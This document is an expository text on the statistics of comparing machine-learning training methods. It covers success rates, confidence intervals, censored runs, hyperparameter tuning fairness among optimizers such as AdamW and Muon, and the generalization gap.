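Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, show how much a comparison depends on the criterion used. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, on seven tasks at once. They compared three ways to set the random noise in the model's actions: a fixed level, a level that a small network learned, and a level that a controller adjusted according to how unfamiliar the situation was and its estimate of how well the model would do.

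Every 20 iterations, they tested the model on each task 30 times. They counted a task as collapsed if the model completed it less than half as often as before fine-tuning. They wrote down four versions of this rule in advance. The main version used all 150 attempts from the last five tests, and the others used only the last test, any two tests in a row, or any single test. The table gives the number of collapsed tasks out of seven.

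| Noise | Seed | Last five tests together | Last test | Two tests in a row | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 1337 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller | 2337 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller | 3337 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed | 1337 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Fixed | 2337 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed | 3337 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned | 1337 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Learned | 2337 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learned | 3337 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

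If we count a run as failed when at least one of its tasks has collapsed, all three runs with learned noise fail under every version. For the other two methods, the number of failed runs depends on the version. It is two or three with fixed noise, and zero or one with the controller.

Two runs account for this. In the controller's run with seed 3337, one task had a threshold of 6 successes in 30 attempts. The model had 5 successes at iteration 160, 10 at 180 and 5 at 200. The run fails if only the last test counts, but one more success in that test would have made it pass. In the fixed-noise run with the same seed, successes on a task with a threshold of 9 fell to 8, 7 and 7 in three consecutive tests and then recovered. That run fails under the rule about two tests in a row but passes under both rules about the end of training.

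The version that counts any single test is the most exposed to evaluation noise. Suppose a model used to complete a task 40% of the time, so the threshold is 20%, and its true rate is now a steady 30%. It would fall below the threshold in about 8% of tests with 30 attempts, and at least once in ten such tests about 55% of the time. Pooling 150 attempts largely removes this noise, but it can hide a collapse in the last few iterations. The fixed-noise run with seed 1337 had four collapsed tasks by the pooled count and seven in the last test. Someone who will use the final model needs to know its state at the end, which is best measured by testing that model with more attempts.

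### Averages that hide failures

Suppose method A scores 80 in all ten runs, while method B scores 95 in eight runs and 0 in two. The table summarizes these scores in several ways. A run counts as a success if it scores at least 50.

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all runs | 80 | 76 |
| Median | 80 | 95 |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 80 | 95 |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% |
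| Mean of successful runs | 80 | 95 |

A has a slightly higher mean than B. B's failures lower its mean, but the mean doesn't show that any runs failed, since ten runs at 76 would have the same mean. B is far ahead on the median and the IQM, neither of which reflects the failures. The IQM drops the lowest quarter of the scores, so up to a quarter of the runs can fail completely without changing it, as long as the rest score the same. When researchers pool scores over many tasks, that quarter can even include all the runs on a task where the method always fails.

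Robust averages are useful when extreme scores are accidents that reveal little about the method. But a failed run is a result of the method, and someone who trains with B will get a useless model one time in five. Agarwal and colleagues, who recommend the IQM, also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. Runs above the target count as zero shortfall, so they can't offset failures. With a target of 80, the gap is 0 for A and 16 for B.

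According to *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021), researchers on arithmetic networks had no standard measure of performance. Madsen and Johansen counted successful seeds, while Heim and colleagues reported the median error. A median error can't distinguish a network that solves a task with 60% of seeds from one that always solves it, because the middle run is a success in both cases.

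The success rate and two averages together explain the mean. With $p$ for the success rate, $s$ for the average score of successful runs and $f$ for the average score of failed runs,

$$\text{mean}=p\,s+(1-p)\,f$$

For B this is $0.8\times95+0.2\times0=76$. Which method is better depends on the use. Someone who can recognize a failed run and start again needs on average $1/0.8=1.25$ runs of B to get a model that scores 95. Someone who can do only one long run may prefer a method that always scores 80.

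### Leaving out the failed runs

Some researchers report only $s$. In a comparison of ways to fine-tune BERT, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) removed failed runs and averaged five successful ones, because failures can lower the average substantially. It judged failure on held-out training examples, which is better than judging it on the data used for the final scores. But the average doesn't show how many attempts it took to get five successes.

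Averaging only the successful runs can also rank methods wrongly, because it is biased against any method that turns failures into mediocre successes. Suppose an old method scores 90 with six seeds and fails with four others, scoring 50, which is no better than guessing. A new method scores 90 with the same six seeds and 80 with the other four. The average of successful runs is 90 for the old method and 86 for the new one, because the four lower-scoring seeds are included only in the new method's average. Over all runs, the old method averages 74 and the new one 86.

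Measuring how networks solve a task makes sense only for runs that succeeded. For example, *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) measured how close the weights came to −1, 0 or 1, the values that exact arithmetic needs, and included only networks that had solved the multiplication task.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, had a similar reason to separate the two groups. He trained a small language model with eight seeds to study how well a network's workings can be read from its weights. He measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict as the model finds the actual text, so lower is better. Five runs ended between 19.0 and 19.7, and three failed, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The failed models seemed easier to read. They scored between 40.7 and 49.2 on how well a unit's weights reveal the inputs that activate it,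 compared with 33.6 to 38.4 for the successful ones. Averaging all eight runs would have given a score of 39.5, instead of 35.5 for the successful runs alone, and overstated how readable a working model of this kind is.

Oskin separated the runs by quality before he measured readability, so the readability results couldn't influence which runs he excluded. He also printed the figures for all eight runs, so readers can calculate other summaries. The mean perplexity is 22.7, which is worse than six of the eight runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) is 19.9, from which a reader could hardly tell that three runs failed.

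A good report gives the success rate, the number of runs started, the average score of the successful runs, and the score of every run. The individual scores take little space and let readers apply a different success threshold. Agarwal and colleagues also ask researchers to publish all individual runs so that others can analyse them.

### How precise is a success rate?

If 7 of 10 runs succeed, the observed rate is $\hat p=0.7$, but the true rate could be quite different. The simplest 95% interval is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It breaks down for extreme results. After 10 successes in 10 runs it has zero width, as if ten runs had proved that the method never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate from which the observed rate is at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. With $z=1.96$, its ends are

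$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 7 successes in 10 runs, the interval is $(0.892\pm0.343)/1.384$, or about 40% to 89%. For 10 of 10 it is 72% to 100%, and for Oskin's 5 of 8 it is 31% to 86%.

Madsen and Johansen used this interval with 100 seeds per network, which makes it much narrower. A layer designed for multiplication solved the multiplication task with 31 of them, so its interval is about 23% to 41%. A more general layer, which had to learn whether to add or multiply, never solved the task, so its interval is 0% to 4%. Such differences would be hard to see in the average error, because a few runs with huge errors can determine most of its value.

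Researchers can compare two success rates with Fisher's exact test. Suppose 7 of 10 runs succeed with one method and 10 of 10 with another. If the methods are equally reliable, the three failures are equally likely to be any three of the 20 runs, and there are 1,140 ways to choose them. In 120 of these, all three failures belong to the first method, so the probability of this result is 10.5%. The opposite result, with all three in the second method, is just as likely, so the p-value is 0.21. With ten runs each, a difference of 30 percentage points is therefore weak evidence that one method is more reliable. If the second method never fails, the first would have to fail in at least five of its ten runs to bring the p-value below 0.05.

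With three runs per method, Fisher's test cannot show a significant difference in failure rate. Even if one method always fails and the other never does, the p-value is 0.10, as Yardımcı and Çoğurcu point out. When they compare fixed noise with their controller, the four versions of the collapse rule give p-values of 0.40, 1.00, 0.10 and 0.40, in the order of the table. They did not treat the 63 combinations of task and run for these three methods as independent observations, because the seven tasks in a run share one set of weights and tend to fail together.

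The number of runs needed follows from the same reasoning as for average scores. The variance of a single success or failure is $p(1-p)$, so for true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a 5% chance of a false positive and 80% power,

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 90% one takes $7.85\times0.30/0.04$, or about 60 runs per method. Fisher's test is more conservative and needs roughly 70. With ten runs per method, it would detect this difference only about 6% of the time. Distinguishing 90% from 95% takes about 430 runs per method by the same formula. Few researchers can do that many runs, so a typical paper can show that a method fails often, but not that it fails slightly less often than another.

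A method that never failed in the experiment may still fail. If its true failure rate is $q$, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 25 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 11.3%. The quick approximation $3/n$ gives 12%. On two of the datasets in Mosbach and colleagues' experiment, none of the 25 seeds failed after longer training, so each result is still compatible with a failure rate of one in nine. It would take 299 runs without a failure to bring the bound below 1%.

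The same formula works for methods that never succeed. For many starting models, none of the eight runs Mao and colleagues did from each model reached 50%. They report an upper limit of 36.9% for the success rate, which is $1-0.025^{1/8}$. They use 0.025 instead of 0.05 because their Clopper-Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. It is wider than Wilson's interval, which would end at 32%, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate. Both intervals include a success rate of 25%, and a method with that rate has about a 10% chance of failing eight times in a row.

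### Does a threshold throw away too much?

With a success threshold of 50, scores of 51 and 95 both count as successes, while 49 counts as a failure. This wastes information if scores vary smoothly. When scores follow a bell curve, detecting a small improvement takes about 1.6 times as many runs with the success count as with the average if the threshold is at the centre, and nearly 8 times as many if it is two standard deviations below. A success rate is therefore unsuitable for studying ordinary seed variance in image classifiers, where hardly any run fails outright.

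Converting scores to success or failure discards much less information when the scores fall into two separate groups, because most of the variation lies between the groups. The exact threshold also matters little, as long as it falls in the gap between them. For Oskin's eight runs, any threshold between 19.7 and 21.6 gives five successes, but a threshold of 22 gives six.

Without a clear gap, the choice of threshold can determine which method has the higher success rate. In the invented example, B succeeds in 80% of runs at any threshold up to 95, while A succeeds in 100% of runs at thresholds up to 80 and in none above that. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by plotting a performance profile, which shows the success rate at every threshold. A single threshold is still useful when the application sets it, for example when a robot that drops more than one part in a hundred can't go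 into service.

A success rate also doesn't measure how long runs took. In Madsen and Johansen's experiments, a plain linear network and a layer designed for addition both learned to add with all 100 seeds, but the linear network took 63,000 steps on average and the addition layer took 490,000. If speed matters and most runs eventually succeed, the time to reach the threshold is a better measure than the success rate.

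Runs that never reach the threshold complicate the average time. Madsen and Johansen averaged only over successful runs. For multiplication, the 31 successful seeds took 3.0 million steps on average, and every run ended after 5 million. Some of the other 69 might have succeeded later, and leaving them out makes the method look faster than it is. Statisticians call such runs censored: all one knows is that the time exceeds the point where observation stopped. The Kaplan–Meier method uses this partial information. If $n_i$ runs were still going without success just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ of them succeeded at that time, the estimated fraction still without success at time $t$ is

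$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose five runs each have a budget of 400 steps. Three succeed after 100, 200 and 300 steps, a power cut ends one after 250 steps, and the last does not succeed within the budget. The estimated fraction without success falls to 80% after 100 steps and to 60% after 200. Only two runs are left at step 300, so one success halves the fraction to 30%, and the estimated success rate is 70%. Dropping the interrupted run would give 75%, and counting it as a failure would give 60%.

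Yardımcı and Çoğurcu applied this approach to failures, measuring the time until any task first tested below its threshold. With fixed noise, this happened at iterations 20, 80 and 120. With the controller, it happened at iteration 160 in one run and not within 200 iterations in the other two. Comparing only the number of failures, three against one, gives a p-value of 0.40. But every fixed-noise run failed before any controller run did. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a complete separation in either direction would be 2 in 20, or 0.10, the lowest p-value possible with three runs per method. The times contain more information than the counts, but they are noisy because they come from single tests of 30 attempts.

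Statistical methods for censored runs assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run was going. A power cut or a budget fixed in advance meets this condition. If a researcher stops a run because it looks hopeless, treating it as censored makes the training method seem better than it is, because the calculation assumes that the stopped run was as likely to succeed as those that continued. Such a run should count as a failure, and the same stopping rule should apply to every training method.

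## How much tuning should each optimizer get?

A comparison that uses many seeds and reports every failed run can still be unfair if one method's settings were badly chosen. *Zeta* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer, tests learning rates on a vision transformer. AdamW classified 57.98% of the validation images correctly at a learning rate of 0.0002, but only 42.58% at 0.0004. Muon's best result was 64.53%, so its lead over AdamW is 6.6 percentage points when AdamW uses 0.0002 and 22.0 points when it uses 0.0004.

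More seeds would not reveal the problem. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 seeds per method would give a 95% interval of about ±0.14 points around the 22-point gap. The interval would be narrow, but it would surround the wrong number. To see why, let $\mu_A^*$ be method A's average score at its best settings, and let $r_A$ be how far its average falls short of that at the settings the researcher used. The experiment then estimates

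$$(\mu_A^*-\mu_B^*)+(r_B-r_A)$$

Only tuning can reduce the second term. Giving both methods the same settings doesn't cancel it, because Muon's best learning rate on this network was 0.0009, more than four times AdamW's.

### When one optimizer can imitate another

For some pairs of optimizers, we can rule out one ranking without running an experiment. SGD with momentum becomes plain SGD when the momentum factor is zero. Tuning the momentum factor along with the learning rate can therefore always fall back on plain SGD, so well-tuned momentum can't do worse than well-tuned SGD. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, call this an inclusion relationship. One optimizer includes another if some choice of its hyperparameters reproduces the other's updates, exactly or as closely as one likes.

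Adam includes momentum in this sense. With $m$ and $v$ for Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, which a learning-rate schedule can offset, the update is

$$m\leftarrow\beta m+(1-\beta)g,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is there to prevent division by zero, and most people leave it at $10^{-8}$. Suppose $\sqrt v$ is 0.001 for one weight and 0.1 for another. With the usual $\epsilon$, the two denominators differ by a factor of 100. With $\epsilon=100$, the denominators are 100.001 and 100.1, so they are practically equal. The update is then close to

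$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,m$$

which is SGD with momentum. To match a momentum learning rate of $\eta'$, Adam needs $\eta=\epsilon\eta'/(1-\beta)$. For $\epsilon=100$, $\eta'=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$, that is a learning rate of 100, while a typical value for Adam is 0.001. A search that keeps $\epsilon$ at its default, or stops at a learning rate of 1, will never find this setting.

If a study finds that momentum beats Adam by more than the noise, its search must therefore have missed Adam's better settings. Choi and colleagues checked this on two earlier studies. In the first, Wilson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that Adam generalized worse than SGD, after tuning only the learning rate and its decay. Choi and colleagues got the same result on CIFAR-10 with the same grid of learning rates. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers they tested reached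 nearly the same test error. The second study used a small language model trained on *War and Peace*. SGD slightly beat Adam when Choi and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, but when they tuned all hyperparameters, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD last.

On CIFAR-10, the final search for Adam covered values of $\epsilon$ from $10^6$ to $10^{10}$. With $\epsilon$ that large, Adam is practically SGD with momentum. The result therefore shows that Adam need not be worse than SGD with momentum on this task, but it is no evidence that separate step sizes for each weight help. They did help in a larger language model, where Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach a target error.

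The argument assumes unlimited tuning, and it doesn't help compare optimizers that can't imitate each other. Choi and colleagues used 10 to 100 trials per optimizer and task, and they note that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. But they had already run experiments to find good search ranges, an effort they say is hard to quantify. The best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across just four tasks, so someone new to a task would not know which range to search.

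### What a limited number of trials can achieve

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, compared 15 optimizers for a user without such experience. They used eight problems, mostly small image tasks, with four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets. The smallest budget was one run with the default settings. The others were 25, 50 and 75 runs with randomly sampled settings. For the last 25 runs of the largest budget, they sampled settings from a narrower range around the best earlier ones. They tuned with one seed and then repeated the best setting with ten. The study took 53,760 runs.

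No optimizer was clearly best, and the rankings changed with the problem, the tuning budget and the learning rate schedule. Tuning helped, but with diminishing returns. With a constant learning rate, 50 tuning trials improved the median result by about 3.4% over the defaults. Running several optimizers with their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning a single one.

Crashes and lucky seeds can't explain much of this. Fewer than 0.5% of the tuning runs failed, a far lower rate than in the reinforcement learning experiments of Irpan or of Li and colleagues. Repeating only the winning setting is a sensible way to divide the compute, because it takes many seeds to measure a small gap between the best settings but only one to rule out a learning rate that performs 15 points worse.

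The search ranges still matter. Schmidt and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate and its two averaging factors but not $\epsilon$, so Adam could not behave like momentum. They found that Nesterov momentum often beat Adam on image classification, and a wider search might have closed that gap. They regard Adam with a fixed $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tunable $\epsilon$ as different optimizers, the first easier to tune and the second more capable. Their benchmark had no transformers, the networks behind current language models, and it predates the matrix-based optimizers that are now the main alternatives to AdamW.

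### How much of a speed-up survives tuning

Papers on new optimizers for language models have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (September 2025, revised October 2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues found that much of this speedup came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Several of the papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for small models. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, so a new optimizer could appear to double the speed without being any better than AdamW.

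Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers, including AdamW, by coordinate descent. They started near the settings each optimizer's inventors recommended. They varied one hyperparameter over a grid while holding the others fixed, and kept the new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through all the hyperparameters until no change helped. In one search for AdamW, a longer warmup (the phase in which the learning rate rises from zero) reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch reduced it to 3.263. This method can get stuck at a setting where no single change helps but changing two hyperparameters together would.

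Full searches took too much compute for the larger models, so for those Wen and colleagues tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or the amount of data. For models with 1.2 billion weights, they predicted the best values from formulas fitted to the smaller models.

They measured speed in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

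$$\hat L(D)=aD^{-b}+c$$

If another optimizer reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion according to the curve, the speed-up was 1.4. The largest speed-up was also about 1.4. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, SOAP and Kron, multiply the gradient of a weight matrix by other matrices instead of rescaling each weight separately. Their speed-up fell from 1.4 for models with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better answers. After the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98%.

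The figure for the largest models is less certain than the others because it depends on predicted settings. Wen and colleagues checked these predictions with a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the predictions were worse for Muon, its true advantage would be larger than 1.1.

They also extrapolated the trend to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with about 20 training tokens per weight. Later results suggest this was too pessimistic, at least for improved versions of Muon. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, but a variant that holds the size of weight matrices constant was 20–30% faster. At 8 billion weights and about 20 tokens per weight, the variant's loss was 0.04 lower than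 AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-weight runs by hand, so uneven tuning could account for some of the gap. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, also found that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights and trillions of training tokens.

### Why loss curves cross

Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer that is ahead partway through training is often behind by the end, so stopping a comparison early saves compute but can lead researchers to choose the wrong one. The loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays.

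A simple picture of training shows how this can happen. Think of the loss as a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Noise in the gradient makes the weights bounce between the sides, which adds to the loss. For a parabola-shaped side and gradient noise with variance $s^2$, the bouncing adds about

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

on average. A higher learning rate therefore means more bouncing, but it also means faster progress along the floor. When the learning rate decays towards zero, the bouncing stops, and only the progress along the floor counts.

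Suppose that halfway through training, optimizer A has a loss of 3.00, including 0.05 from bouncing, and optimizer B has a loss of 3.04, including 0.14 from bouncing. Without the bouncing, A would be at 2.95 and B at 2.90, so B will overtake A as the learning rate falls, even if neither makes further progress along the floor. Like B, the Muon variant with constant matrix sizes started slightly worse than ordinary Muon and overtook it as the learning rate decayed.

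A checkpoint from the middle of a long run doesn't show what a shorter run would have achieved, because the shorter run would have finished decaying its learning rate by then. To compare optimizers at several training lengths, a researcher has to run each optimizer separately at each length, with a complete schedule. Wen and colleagues did this and found that the ranking changed with training length. Muon was the best of the matrix-based optimizers with up to about 80 tokens per weight, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at about 160.

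### Two careful studies with different rankings

For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models using about 30,000 hours of GPU time, which is as much tuning effort as one could reasonably ask. Yet they ranked Muon below the two best optimizers at 720 million weights. These were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which corrects the gradient to make it less noisy.

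Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor optimizers that average out the noise. Small batches may have favored AdEMAMix, but they did not favor MARS, which did poorly with the smallest batches in Semenov and colleagues' experiments and rose to second place with larger ones. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies directly conflict only over MARS and Muon.

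Tuning is a better explanation for the results at 720 million weights, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. They mostly carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better for a model of similar size. Semenov and colleagues also tried five learning rates on a small model. An improved version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest of the five, so an even higher rate might have worked better. MARS did about equally well at all five rates, so a limit of 0.002 would have hurt Muon more than MARS.

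Wen and colleagues also tuned two learning rates for Muon, one for the weight matrices and one for the weights it leaves to AdamW, such as those that represent the tokens. This extra tuning probably matters less. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), varying the second rate between half and 2.8 times its usual value changed Muon's loss by at most 0.021, while Muon's lead over AdamW was between 0.03 and 0.20. Repeating the comparison at 720 million weights with learning rates up to 0.008 would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

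### A competition that counts tuning

In all these studies, researchers tuned other people's optimizers, so the inventors can object to the settings. When inventors run the comparison themselves, they control the baseline. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) proposed the AlgoPerf competition to avoid both problems. Each team submits its own method, and the organizers run all of them on identical hardware.

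AlgoPerf measures how long a training method takes to reach a target validation score. The tasks include image classification, speech recognition and translation, and each has a fixed network, dataset, target score and time limit. A method that doesn't reach the target within the limit gets an infinite time for that task. A method's overall score comes from its performance profile, which gives, for each factor $\tau$, the fraction of tasks on which the method took at most $\tau$ times as long as the fastest entry. For example, if a method was within 1.5 times the fastest on six of eight tasks, its profile is at 75% for $\tau=1.5$. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

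Teams can enter under either of two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, a team submits a range for each hyperparameter, the same for all tasks. The organizers sample five settings from these ranges and count only the training time of the fastest. They repeat this with five different seeds and take the median. Under self-tuning, the method runs without outside tuning, and any time it spends trying out settings counts as training time.

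The submission has to specify everything a user would need, including the search ranges and regularization (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay). An update formula that leaves these choices to the user is not a complete method. Dahl and colleagues found that AdamW scored higher than SGD with momentum largely because good search ranges were easier to choose for AdamW. This advantage doesn't count in Choi and colleagues' argument, which concerns only what an optimizer can do after unlimited tuning.

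With five trials, the ranges have to be narrow. Suppose that for each hyperparameter, a third of the range works well, independently of the others. With $d$ hyperparameters and $k$ random trials, the chance that at least one trial gets all of them right is

$$1-\left(1-3^{-d}\right)^k$$

For five trials, this is 87% with one hyperparameter and 17% with three. It would take 54 trials to get back to 87%.

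Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won under external tuning. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum (NAdamW). Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages past weights instead of decaying the learning rate, won under self-tuning. It was about 8% faster than its baseline, which no other self-tuning entry beat.

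Distributed Shampoo won because it did reasonably well on nearly every task. It was the fastest on only two of the eight, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry reached the target on all eight tasks, and only one could reliably train the image classifier ResNet-50 to its target. The average speed-ups treat a missed target as if the method had reached it just after the time limit, so they can be far from the true difference on tasks where a method missed the target.

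The scoring has some drawbacks. A near miss earns no credit, and a method's score depends on which others take part, as *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) points out. On a task that involved predicting molecular properties, one entry was so fast that several others lost their credit, because the rules gave none to entries that took more than four times as long as the fastest.

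Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues repeated the self-tuning contest in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), with 13 entries, newer hardware and a ninth task, language modeling. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix but in practice a well-tuned AdamW. Its slow average hardly took effect, because it was set to phase in over 500,000 steps and no task was planned for more than about 113,000. An AdEMAMix entry whose slow average did take effect came twelfth, even though it was faster than the baseline on language modeling.

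Muon came sixth, but when the organizers made all targets 12% easier, it came first. It often came close to a target without reaching it. Better hyperparameters raised Muon's score from 0.31 to 0.42, while dividing its matrix calculations among the GPUs added only 0.02 to 0.04.

### Equal trials, equal compute, or each method at its best?

People disagree about optimizers partly because they mean different things by a fair comparison. One could give each method the same number of trials or the same amount of compute, or compare the best result each can achieve, and the winner can depend on which standard is used.

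For the 2026 benchmark, Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 random settings for each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. One of the optimizers, DiLoCo, alternates between ordinary AdamW steps and a second, outer update. The researchers scored each setting by dividing the time limit by the time it took to reach the target, so a higher score is better. When a run didn't reach the target, they used the trend of its validation score to estimate how long it would have taken. The table shows the average score over the tasks.

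| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hyperparameters tuned | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Best setting for each task | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Best single setting for all tasks | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Settings with a score of 0.2 or less | 70% | 71% | 1% | 85% |

The ranking of the four optimizers depends on how the user will tune, even though all four had the same 100 trials in the comparison. Muon is the best choice for someone who can tune for each task, while NAdamW is slightly ahead when one setting is used for everything. DiLoCo is best for someone who can run at most five trials, because almost any setting works tolerably.

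Giving each optimizer the same number of trials is the easiest standard to check, but it is only roughly fair. Five trials cover one hyperparameter much better than they cover seven. Prior knowledge is also unequal, since AdamW's usual settings reflect years of other people's experiments. A newer method can also benefit from earlier tuning. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) notes that the later records in a popular speed contest use settings tuned around Muon, which makes those records hard for a lightly tuned challenger to beat.

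Comparing optimizers at equal compute accounts for the extra time some of them need per step. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and on a small vision transformer with two versions of an image dataset. Each optimizer got 23 tuning trials per task, and the chosen settings were run with five seeds. After the same amount of data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, but it processed data at 34–47% of AdamW's speed. At equal training time, Muon's average validation loss over the run was about 20% better on images, while AdamW's was 3–7% better on language.

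This result is weak evidence about large models. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation of Muon on a single GPU, and its optimizer steps took more than half of the training time. According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation can reduce the extra time per step to less than 10%. The result of a comparison at equal time always depends on the implementation as well as the optimizer.

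Tuning time should count as well. Akhtar and colleagues drew random subsets of the 23 trials to estimate how much worse the result would be with fewer trials. With a single trial, the expected loss was 7.5% above the best for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon. With ten trials, it was 0.1% and 0.7%. Their version of Muon would finish about 8 to 11 trials in the time AdamW needs for 23, so the shorter search would raise its loss by less than about 1%. The time that Muon's slower steps add to the final run matters much more.

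Comparing each method at its best matches Choi and colleagues' argument, and it suits a company that will spend far more on the final run than on tuning. The difficulty is that nobody knows when the search has found the best setting. A researcher can at least check that the best values lie inside the search ranges and that further trials have stopped helping. For the second check, one can plot the expected best score against the number of trials. If a search produced $N$ scores, sorted from lowest to highest as $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(N)}$, the expected best of $k$ randomly chosen trials is

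$$\sum_{i=k}^{N}x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

For scores of 60, 70 and 80, the expected best score is 70 after one trial, 76.7 after two and 80 after three. The curve is still rising at three trials, so a longer search would probably find something better. A flat curve is reassuring only if the search ranges were wide enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, no number of trials with $\epsilon$ fixed at its default would have made Adam behave like momentum.

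Plotting this curve for both methods also avoids having to choose one number of tuning trials for everyone. A method that is ahead at every point plotted is the better choice throughout that range. If the curves cross, as they did for DiLoCo and Muon, the better choice depends on how many trials the user can run.

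## What does training loss show that test accuracy does not?

An optimizer can win on test accuracy without being better at optimizing. Its direct job is to lower the loss on the training data, while test accuracy also depends on how well the result carries over to new data. Measuring the loss on both kinds of data separates the two effects:

$$L_{\text{test}}=L_{\text{train}}+(L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}})$$

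The term in parentheses is the generalization gap. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because a high training loss and a large gap have different remedies. Suppose two networks both have a test loss of 0.50. The first has a training loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.05. It fits its training examples poorly, so a better learning rate, more steps or a larger network may help. The second has a training loss of 0.05 and a gap of 0.45. Fitting the training data perfectly would lower its test loss by at most 0.05 if the gap stayed the same, so more data or stronger regularization is more likely to help.

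### Four possible results

The difference in test loss between two methods is the difference in their training loss plus the difference in their generalization gaps, where a method's gap is its test loss minus its training loss. The new method can do better or worse than the old one on either the training data or the test data.

| Training loss of the new method | Test result of the new method | What this suggests |
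|---|---|---|
| Lower | Better | It optimizes better, and the improvement carries over to new data |
| Lower | Worse | It optimizes better but has a larger gap, so it may need more regularization or fewer steps |
| Higher | Better | It has a smaller gap, because it regularizes or because it fits the data less far |
| Higher | Worse | It optimizes worse, so its learning rate or training length may be wrong |

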